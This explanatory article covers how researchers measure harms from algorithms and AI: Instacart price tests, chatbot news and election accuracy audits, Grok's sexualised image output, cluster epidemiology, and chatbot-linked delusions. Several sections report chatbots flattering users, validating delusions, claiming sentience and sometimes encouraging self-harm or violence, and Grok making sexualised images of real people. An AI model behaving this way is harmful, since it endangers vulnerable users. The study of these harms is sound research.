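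The screenshots show how much prices varied but not what they would have been without the test, so they can't establish whether anyone was overcharged. Instacart told the researchers that "most customers see the standard price". At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If that was the standard price, the other shoppers got a discount. At the Target in North Canton, by contrast, nearly 63% of shoppers had one of the two lowest basket totals, so a minority seems to have paid extra.

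The researchers also compared Instacart's prices by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and past use of the service, and found no statistically significant differences. This supports Instacart's statement that it assigned prices at random and used no personal data, although a test of 193 people spread over five sessions could easily miss a small difference. But Instacart said that brands advertising on its service may use shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. At one Washington Safeway, everyone saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked larger to some shoppers than to others.

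### What random prices cost a family

Groundwork Collaborative's $1,200 figure is what a family that spends $17,424 a year on groceries would lose annually if it always got the highest price instead of the lowest. The North Canton results show what happens if prices are random.

The North Canton results show what happens if prices are random.

| Basket total | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|
| $84.43 or $84.81 | 63% |
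| $84.92 | about 3% |
| $87.91 | 21% |
| $90.47 | 13% |

The highest total is 7% above the lowest, but the average shopper's total is about $86.08, 2% above the lowest. A family that drew a new total from this table every week would pay about $340 more a year than one that always got the lowest total. About 95% of such families would end the year within $120 of the average.

However, random assignment does not guarantee that customers are reassigned each week. Instacart says it assigned customers to test groups by product category and location. If it picked a family's group at random and kept the family there for a year, a family in a higher-priced group would keep paying more. The volunteers' results suggest that each shopper had something like a personal price list. Nearly everyone in the Saint Paul session fell into one of seven groups, and everyone within a group saw identical prices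 for every item. If Instacart had set each item's price separately at random, there would have been almost as many price combinations as shoppers.

The best estimate therefore depends mainly on how long a shopper kept the same list. Instacart called the experiments "short-term". If that means a few weeks, $340 is a much better estimate than $1,200. The researchers could have checked this by asking the same volunteers to shop again a month later.

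Neither figure includes what may be the larger cost. If a retailer learns from an experiment that shoppers will tolerate a higher price and then charges everyone that price, all its customers pay more. A simultaneous test would not detect the increase, because every volunteer would see the same price. According to Quartz, Instacart began offering these pricing experiments to retailers in 2023 and limited them to ten partners. It advertised that its pricing software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%.

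### Thirteen days in December

The groups published their results on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the tests on 22 December. PYMNTS reports that Instacart promised two families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would "see the same prices—period", though retailers could still charge different prices at different stores. In a statement quoted in Good Morning America's *Instacart ends price tests on groceries after customer feedback* (2025), Instacart said it "fell short" of expectations for some customers.

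The study contributed to this by making the price differences public, but Instacart was also under pressure from the government. According to Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had questioned the company about its pricing software. The campaigners' own account, Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), credits the FTC's inquiry, action in Congress, press coverage and anger on social media. Nobody can say which of these was decisive. Shopifreaks' *Instacart ends its controversial dynamic price testing program* (2025) notes that a week before ending the tests, Instacart had agreed to pay $60 million to settle a separate FTC case about service fees and marketing. That settlement did not result from the study, but it may have made the company more eager to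 avoid another dispute with the agency.

Three measures on algorithmic pricing predate the volunteers' results, so the study cannot have prompted them. New York had already passed a law requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Representative Greg Casar had introduced a federal bill in July 2025 to ban such pricing, and the sponsor of a California bill on grocery prices had postponed it until 2026. The study is also weak support for these measures, because they concern prices based on personal data. If Instacart assigned prices at random, as the volunteers' results suggest, a ban on using personal data would not have stopped the practice.

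### Thirty questions about the news

Chatbots need a different kind of test, because two different answers to the same question may both be true. Researchers have to decide in advance what to ask and what a good answer would contain. In February 2025 the BBC reported significant problems in 51% of the answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then organised a larger test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries.

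For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, chosen from those that audiences had asked. Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

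The 45% figure counts answers with a significant issue of any kind, not just inaccurate ones. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited source did not support and answers that gave no source. Gemini raised the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Across the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant issue of any kind.

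The broadcasters also began each question with an instruction to use their own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster DW. This helped them learn how assistants handle it, but few people type such instructions. The instruction also gave the assistants another way to fail. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of the broadcaster's satirical segments but linked to a *Telegraph* video instead.

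The graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using. They knew the material better than most outsiders would, but their employers wanted AI companies to give publishers more control over their content. That interest could matter more when a journalist judges whether an answer gives enough context than when she checks a quotation against a transcript, where it matters little.

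The BBC's journalists found significant issues in 37% of answers in the second test, down from 51% in the first. AI companies may have responded to the first test, as some makers of face-analysis software did after an audit called Gender Shades, or their models may have improved for other reasons. The BBC and EBU had also revised the questions and used free versions of the assistants this time, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. The EBU (2025) has since asked regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

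### Voting rules and the developer interface

For its test before the 2026 midterms, Innovating for the Public Good used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as its questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven services by late October, covering 63 close races. In the October sample of answers about how to vote, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

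Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections. McQue reported all three responses for NPR.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. A developer interface lets software send questions straight to a model, which makes it practical to collect thousands of answers. But the website or app that voters use may add hidden instructions, filters and election notices. ISD used developer interfaces for five of the six chatbots in its own voting test and warns that its results may therefore differ from what a voter would see.

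The nonprofit's reply takes the right approach, because asking the same questions through both interfaces tests the objection directly. How convincing it is depends on the number of questions. If Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the developer interface and 20% of the time on the website, the researchers would need nearly 180 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only a few dozen answers from each, the error rates could look similar despite that difference.

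ISD's results agree with the nonprofit's. In June 2026 it found that 12% of English answers about voting in ten states were wrong or outdated. It judged 89% of ChatGPT's answers accurate and complete but only 64% of Claude's. ISD also reached Claude through a developer interface, so its results don't resolve Anthropic's objection. Meta offered no comparable interface, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand. Consumer products can evidently do badly too, since only 61% of the chatbot's answers were accurate and complete, and two gave the wrong date for Election Day.

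Both tests found that Spanish speakers got worse service. In ISD's test, the share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Asking again, and deciding what is wrong

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If it gives a wrong registration deadline one time in five, a researcher who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the mistake, and one who asks ten times has an 11% chance. ISD asked each question once in each language, state and chatbot. That is enough to estimate an average over many questions, but not how reliably a chatbot answers any one of them. ISD describes the differences between chatbots as indicative. With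 150 English answers from each, the margin of error is about eight percentage points for chatbots that scored near 64%, so a gap between 61% and 66% could be due to chance.

Asking the same questions many times does not make up for asking too few different ones. In the EBU's test, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have given a very different average, no matter how many broadcasters asked them.

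Innovating for the Public Good asked its questions for months, so it could track a particular mistake over time. On 20 October, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up its data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) identified 869 answers that had quoted the firm's polls, on 83 of the 85 days since 24 July. Most of these answers cited websites that collect polls. Before the admission, a grader checking the answers against published polls would have marked them correct.

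Testers also have to decide which answers count as wrong. At ISD, researchers first wrote full answers from official sources. A language model then compared each chatbot's reply with the written answer, and seven analysts decided the final grades. Analysts later regraded 300 replies to see whether they agreed with the original grades. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which testers voted on the answers, and a majority rated about half of them inaccurate. Voting limits the influence of one harsh grader, but it does not correct a mistake that most graders share.

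How answers are graded can change the result more than which chatbot is tested. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test that gave six chatbots addresses from every county in the United States. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. In the Forum AI test that Bloomberg Government covered, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error.

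| What the chatbots had to do | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 30 news questions | Any significant issue | 45% |
| The same | A significant issue with accuracy | 20% |
| Answer English questions about voting in ten states | Incomplete, unclear, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| The same | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Answer common questions about how to vote | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
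| The same | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Write a voter guide for an address | District not named | 48% |

The 5.9% is probably the most useful of these figures for a voter, because it leaves out harmless mistakes. It also depends most on the graders' judgement, since they have to imagine what the voter would do next.

### What a script leaves out

All these tests asked a single question with no earlier conversation, whereas a real user's chatbot may remember months of conversations. NewsGuard, a company that tests chatbots on false news stories, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that answers can change with factors such as subscription level, location, language and chat history.

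*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that scripted tests are unsuitable for an important class of harms from AI systems that adapt to their users. Older recommendation systems chose from a fixed list, so a tester could try many inputs and record the results. A chatbot that adapts to its user writes something new each time and may change its tone and assumptions as it learns about her. Cha, a researcher at Microsoft and Stanford, says most audits wrongly assume that researchers can define harm without studying real use, that members of a demographic group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time. For example, a user might at first welcome recipes from her own culture but later find it insulting that the chatbot suggests little else.

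Cha's position paper gives no count of the harms that scripted tests have missed, and one of its examples shows that such tests can detect some effects of personalisation. Other researchers found that a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people, which a tester can discover by changing only the name. Researchers could also give test accounts weeks of scripted conversation before asking the test questions.

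Even then, no real person would be behind the account. The test could show that a chatbot discourages a lonely user from logging off, but not whether a lonely person would stay, or see her friends less as a result. Cha's argument is therefore hard to answer for emotional dependence, but it is much weaker for voting deadlines, where a wrong answer is wrong whoever receives it. Cha also limits the argument to harms that people can recognise and report themselves, and a voter given a wrong deadline or a shopper shown a high price may not notice a problem.

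### From 20,000 images to three million

Researchers who search for bad cases cannot calculate a rate from what they find. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had a language model play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They kept the situations where the groups' choices differed by a statistically significant amount, and rewrote and retested others up to three times. This produced 506 cases of apparent bias from 804 starting points. With four attempts at the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce a case from up to 19% of the starting points. Alexander and colleagues say that the collection does not show how common bias is.

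Researchers can estimate a total from a random sample, as they did during a scandal in early 2026. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had gained a feature that let X users alter photographs of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that X had sued over earlier research, set out to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had produced. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH drew 20,000 images at random from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X since 29 December.

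The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images likely to show children. The totals follow by simple proportion:

4.62 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = about 3.0 million sexualised images

4.62 million × 101 ÷ 20,000 = about 23,300 sexualised images of children

Each image in the sample therefore represents about 231 on X. The sample is large enough that the first total has a 95% margin of error of only about 31,000 either way. The second total is much less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Any error in the 4.62 million figure would change both totals in proportion.

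### When software does the sorting

Those margins assume that CCDH put every image in the right category. It relied on AI-assisted classification, which makes two kinds of mistake. If the software wrongly flags a share f of innocent images and misses a share m of sexualised ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

If both error rates were 5%, the true share of sexualised images would be 66.7% rather than 65%, and the total would be 3.1 million. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out when most of the images really are sexualised.

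The same software could be badly misleading about the images of children. If it wrongly flagged just one image in 200, it would produce about 100 false alarms in a sample of 20,000, almost as many as the 101 images counted. The estimate of 23,000 therefore depends on how well those 101 images were checked. A person checking each one could remove the false alarms, but would not find any children the software had missed among the other 19,899.

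Counts by other groups provide a better check than arithmetic. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure of 273,000 a day included men and children. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images for the nonprofit AI Forensics between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

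The estimates for children are harder to reconcile. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of the images in its sample showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's 0.5%. The AI Forensics figure includes 18-year-olds and is not restricted to sexualised images. AI Forensics also used Google's Gemini to judge ages, and no software can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a photograph.

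The three million figure counts sexualised images, not victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. MLex's headline nevertheless calls all three million "deepfakes", and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes them as images of women and children, although CCDH also counted men. The detection company Copyleaks looked specifically for images made without consent. Indicator reports that Copyleaks found roughly one a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December and called this estimate conservative. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Most of the gap must come from what each group counted and how much of Grok's output it watched, and the number of people harmed could lie anywhere in between.

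CCDH also counted only what Grok posted publicly on X. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that some people had used the separate Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. A sample from X cannot be used to estimate how many such images exist.

### Officials were already acting

CCDH published its estimate on 22 January 2026, after most of the official response had begun. TechSpot listed France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil as investigating early that month. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, according to a note in a risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that X restricted the feature the same day. The separate app reportedly still undressed real people in images, according to the same article. Several countries had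 banned Grok by the time the estimate appeared.

CCDH's estimate of three million therefore cannot have caused these decisions. AI Forensics published its smaller study on 5 January, early enough to have influenced some of them, but the images were public and victims were already complaining. CCDH showed the scale of the problem to people who already knew it existed. The Times article that reported the estimate was among the documents for a House Judiciary Committee hearing on 4 February.

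With Instacart, the order was the other way round, because nobody could object to the price differences until the volunteers had revealed them.

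## Reports from people who say AI harmed them

Audits and random samples measure what a system does, but researchers who want to know what happened to its users often have to start with people who say it harmed them, because nobody else has noticed the harm. Residents of polluted neighbourhoods did something similar in the 1970s, when they began counting the sick people on their own streets. Officials objected that the residents had a stake in the result, and the same objection applies to people who report harm from chatbots.

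### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical company buried about 21,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. The school board then bought the land for a dollar and built a school there, and developers put up houses around it. In August 1978 New York State declared a health emergency and began buying the homes of the 239 families nearest the canal. The state saw no need to move the several hundred families who lived just beyond them.

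Lois Gibbs, who lived in that outer area and led its homeowners' association, organised a telephone survey of illness. When residents marked the cases on a map, the cases seemed to follow old, filled-in streambeds that might have carried chemicals away from the canal. Beverly Paigen, a state cancer researcher in Buffalo, helped them compare homes on wet ground with homes on dry ground. Paigen counted birth defects in 9 of 16 children born in the wet area between 1974 and 1978.

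Doctors find a major birth defect in about 3% of American babies. At that rate, 16 births would include about half a case on average. The comparison is rough because parents may have reported defects too minor for an official count. With only 16 births, the underlying rate could also be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

The state health department objected that the residents had a stake in the result and that no doctor had confirmed the illnesses. Gibbs recalled that officials called the survey "useless housewife data". The residents' numbers were weak, but their idea about the streambeds was specific enough for the department to test. It examined the wet areas itself, found more miscarriages and underweight babies than it expected, and in February 1979 advised pregnant women and families with children under two to leave.

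The government offered to relocate the remaining families on weaker evidence. In May 1980 the EPA reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, in a pilot study with no comparison group. Within days President Carter declared a second emergency and offered to relocate about 700 families. A later Centers for Disease Control (CDC) study with a comparison group found no more damage in residents than in other people in Niagara Falls. By then Congress had passed the Superfund law of December 1980, which pays for cleaning up toxic sites. Publicity about Love Canal did much to get the law passed.

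The state later traced about 5,000 former residents and found 304 cancers between 1979 and 1996, slightly fewer than state rates predicted. It also found somewhat more birth defects than expected among the children of women who had lived there. These findings give some support to the residents' fears about pregnancy but little to their fears about cancer, although a follow-up that ended in 1996 would miss cancers that take longer to appear.

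### Twelve children in Woburn

Anne Anderson's young son developed leukaemia in Woburn, Massachusetts, in 1972, and she kept meeting local parents whose children had it too. She suspected the tap water, which tasted and smelled bad. In 1979 the state closed two of the city's wells, G and H, after tests found trichloroethylene and other industrial solvents in them. Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, asked readers of the local newspaper to report cases and mapped 12, about half of them within a few blocks of one another.

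The state health department and the CDC confirmed the count in 1981. They found 12 cases of childhood leukaemia between 1969 and 1979, where national rates predicted 5.3. They did not accept that water was the cause. The investigators found no differences between the sick children and healthy local children, and nobody had tested the wells for solvents before 1979.

Residents then worked with statisticians at Harvard, who trained about 300 volunteers to telephone households across the city and ask about pregnancies and children's illnesses. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen's *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1986) reported 20 leukaemia cases between 1964 and 1983, when 9.1 were expected. Children whose homes had received more water from wells G and H were more likely to have leukaemia, although the wells could account for only part of the excess.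 Mothers whose homes had received more of that water also reported more newborn deaths in the 1970s, and more of certain birth defects.

Critics, including scientists at the CDC, said that volunteer callers from a frightened town might have led parents to give the answers the callers expected. The Harvard team pointed out that state engineers did not publish their estimates of which streets had received the well water until after the interviews, so neither the callers nor the parents could easily have tailored the answers to those estimates.

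The sociologist Phil Brown, who studied Woburn, named the practice "popular epidemiology" in 1987. He used the term for cases in which lay people gather data on an illness, recruit experts, and press for action on the result. Residents often notice a pattern first because they know who is ill. They may also disagree with officials about which mistake is worse. Waiting for strong evidence avoids false alarms, but a parent may be more afraid of drinking the water in the meantime.

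Woburn's campaign helped persuade Massachusetts to set up a cancer registry, so that other towns would not have to count their own cases. Eight families sued the companies they blamed, and one of them, W. R. Grace, settled in 1986 for a reported $8 million. In 1997 the state published a follow-up study comparing 19 children who had leukaemia with 37 who did not. Children whose mothers had drunk water from the two wells during pregnancy had about eight times the odds of leukaemia, and the odds rose with the amount of water. That estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 95 times. The state found no link between leukaemia and the water children drank after birth.

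### Clusters found first and tested afterwards

Among towns where statisticians expected 5.3 cases, about one in 120 would have 12 or more by chance alone. Woburn came to attention because of its cases, so its count is not the strong evidence it would have been if somebody had picked the town before looking. Among 1,000 towns of that size, about eight would have 12 or more cases by chance, and parents in all eight would have reason to suspect something local. Statisticians compare this to a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes that are closest together.

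Choosing the boundaries after seeing the cases makes the problem worse. A person looking at a map can draw the line around whichever blocks have the most cases, and six cases in a few blocks look more alarming than 12 in a city. At Love Canal, residents thought of the streambeds after they had seen where the sick people lived.

The remedy is to test the idea on data that didn't suggest it, such as cases from other years. In Woburn, subtracting the original 12 cases from Harvard's 20 leaves eight, compared with about 3.8 expected after the same subtraction. Chance would produce eight or more about one time in 25. This is much less striking than one in 120, but it is a fairer test. Harvard's pregnancy data helped for the same reason, since nobody had picked Woburn for its stillbirths.

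### A support group's questionnaires

Since 2025, people who say chatbots damaged their minds or their families have been finding one another. The Human Line Project, a Canadian nonprofit, began as a handful of people talking on Reddit, and by January 2026 its support group had about 200 members, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some members had been through what they call "spirals", long conversations with a chatbot that ended in false beliefs or a breakdown, and others were relatives of people who had. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, told Futurism that people had submitted 350 cases by March 2026.

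The project's staff and volunteers search Reddit and other forums for stories and send questionnaires to the people involved or to those close to them, The Logic reports. Others find the project through press coverage. The Pulitzer Center describes a man who had a crisis after long conversations with Grok, recovered, and came across the project in a news article months later. The project also puts people in touch with lawyers, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). All of these routes are more likely to reach severe cases and people who already blame a chatbot.

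In September 2026, psychiatrists at King's College London analysed questionnaires that their group had collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026 (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*). They removed duplicates and responses with too little detail from the original 237, leaving 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and marked whether it described particular symptoms, events and chatbot behaviour.

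They judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts. The most common theme, in 47 of them, was that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four people described the suicide of a relative or someone else close to them.

First-hand and second-hand accounts differed so much that an average of the two can mislead.

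| | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions present | 48% | 62% |
| Person lost insight into their condition | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Admitted to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | Form did not ask |

Some of these differences probably arise because users and relatives could notice different things. People with a delusion seldom recognise it, while a relative may see it clearly but never read the conversation. The form for relatives also included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which may have prompted some of the 84%. The overall figure of 32% for earlier psychiatric illness is certainly too low, because the form for relatives had no question about it. Among people who reported their own experience, more than half had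 a previous diagnosis.

Morrin and colleagues disclose that Brisson co-wrote the paper, though the King's team did the coding. They also disclose that two of the psychiatrists have received OpenAI funding for other research.

### How far the raters agreed

The raters often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion. To measure this, the King's team used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

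kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For delusions, the raters gave the same answer on 70.8% of accounts, and kappa was 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Those two figures imply that the raters would have agreed on about 39% of accounts by chance alone.

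A third rater settled the 54 or so disagreements, so the total of 102 depends heavily on one person's judgement. Researchers usually call agreement of 0.52 moderate, and that level is understandable here. A psychiatrist would normally ask a patient how firmly he holds a belief and what would change his mind, and a few paragraphs on a web form may not answer either question.

Kappa can also show when a high agreement rate is misleading. The raters agreed 93.5% of the time on whether the person had harmed somebody else, but kappa was only 0.27. Hardly any accounts mentioned such harm, so two raters could agree on nearly all of them just by almost always answering "no".

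### Nineteen people's conversations

An account written months later cannot show what the chatbot wrote, so researchers need the conversations themselves. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026, Moore, Anthis and colleagues analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people. They recruited participants through the Human Line Project, public announcements and word of mouth, and journalists referred some people whose cases they had reported on. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2025.

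The team read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot describing itself as sentient. There were too many messages for a small team to label by hand, so they had Google's Gemini score each message for each behaviour, using the three previous messages as context. They then checked 560 labels themselves. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Agreement was much lower for some behaviours. For chatbots misrepresenting what they can do, kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance.

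Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and described users or their ideas as very important in 37.5%. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Romantic interest may have kept people talking, or people already deeply involved may have been more likely to express it.

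Two researchers checked every message the software had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of its responses to suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two rates at which the chatbot encouraged or assisted the user, 17% in one passage and 33.3% elsewhere. The 17% is probably a mistake, because 16.7% is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence.

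These percentages describe 19 unusual people. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so it means little that all the remaining logs did. They also had no ordinary conversations for comparison. They classed more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, meaning that the messages flattered or sided with the user, but this category included messages that simply summarised what the user had written. Someone asking for help with a cover letter might get many such messages too.

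*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same 19 people, examined how users and chatbots influenced each other. A chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. A user's delusional messages had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies that faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. Over time, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones.

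This makes it less likely that the chatbots merely echoed what users already believed, but it does not settle the matter. A user who slept less each night and grew more manic might write prompts that drew stranger replies, then write stranger messages himself regardless of what the chatbot had answered. An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would require trying to make people delusional, which Mehta and colleagues rightly call unethical.

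### What a safety signal is good for

The questionnaires and chat logs cannot show how common the problem is, because the people who contacted the group are not a random sample of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and nobody knows how many others were affected.

The reports cannot prove that AI caused an illness either, because some people would have become ill anyway. International studies find that roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 225,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would develop one in a year even if the product had no effect on them. Many would keep using it as they became ill, and their families would later find pages of disturbing conversation. Those families would have good reason to write to the Human Line Project, and nothing in their accounts would distinguish these cases from ones that a chatbot had caused.

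In the King's data, harm most often began between April and September 2025. That April, ChatGPT got an unusually flattering version and a feature that let it draw on past conversations. But the dates do not establish the cause, because chatbot use was also growing, and the group opened its form in August, when people would have been most likely to report recent harm.

Doctors who monitor medicines call this kind of evidence a safety signal, a pattern in reports that suggests a possible harm and gives investigators something specific to check. A signal can justify asking patients a new question or testing a product in a new way long before anyone knows how common the harm is.

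Psychiatrists have begun to make checks that are impossible through a web form. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for a master's thesis. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT's replies repeatedly supported this belief. Doctors found no drug use, physical illness, or family history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time. Such an episode can therefore happen to somebody with no known vulnerability, though he might have become manic without ChatGPT, since mania often first appears at about his age.

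Hospital records provide another check because they do not depend on anyone joining a support group. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have harmed their mental health. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, considers serious cases rare and more likely in people who were already ill, though he accepts that they occur in others. It is still unclear whether these delusions are a new kind or an old kind with a new subject, as Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* notes.

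*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) also uses the donated conversations to test newer models. Each model receives part of a real conversation and writes the next reply, which software checks for the behaviours in the original study. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2% of the replies tested. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, did so in 15.6%.

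Part of this apparent fivefold improvement is a selection effect, as in a cancer cluster, because the researchers picked these passages for their bad original replies. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same passages, its rate was 50.3%. The fair comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large drop. Long conversations remained a weakness. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The test exists because 18 people shared their worst conversations, and a company could run it before releasing a model.

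### One week in April

Public complaints can work much faster than this. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o without much notice. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, agreeing with conspiracy theories, and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. By 29 April, about a week later, OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped the update.

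The fault was unusually easy to report. It affected almost every ChatGPT user, so anyone who doubted a screenshot could test it themselves. Many of the examples were funny, which helped them spread. OpenAI could also fix the fault simply by restoring the previous version.

At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners who had come to believe that ChatGPT had chosen them for a divine mission. Many of these episodes had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not explain all of them. Nobody could reproduce an episode in five minutes, and OpenAI could not undo one by restoring an earlier version. Dai and colleagues suspect that the platform also mattered, because likes and reposts on X showed how many people had the same complaint, while each long Reddit post read as one family's misfortune. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and the difference between the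 faults may be a sufficient explanation. In August 2025, four months after these reports, OpenAI announced changes that included referrals to outside help for users who seemed to be at risk.

### Pooling reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a way to notice problems that are too slow or too dull to go viral. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience at any time. An administrator would pool the reports and look for patterns, having decided in advance which ones would trigger action. News-based incident collections, by contrast, list separate events involving many systems.

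The administrator could be the company itself, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a nonprofit. A company can fix a fault but may prefer not to disclose it, while a nonprofit can publish but has no access to usage data and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that checked Uber couriers' pay and no longer exists.

The main model for collecting such reports is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration run. Anybody in the United States can report an illness that followed a vaccination. Officials check whether a particular illness appears after a particular vaccine more often than it normally would. They do not treat a single report as proof that the vaccine caused the illness.

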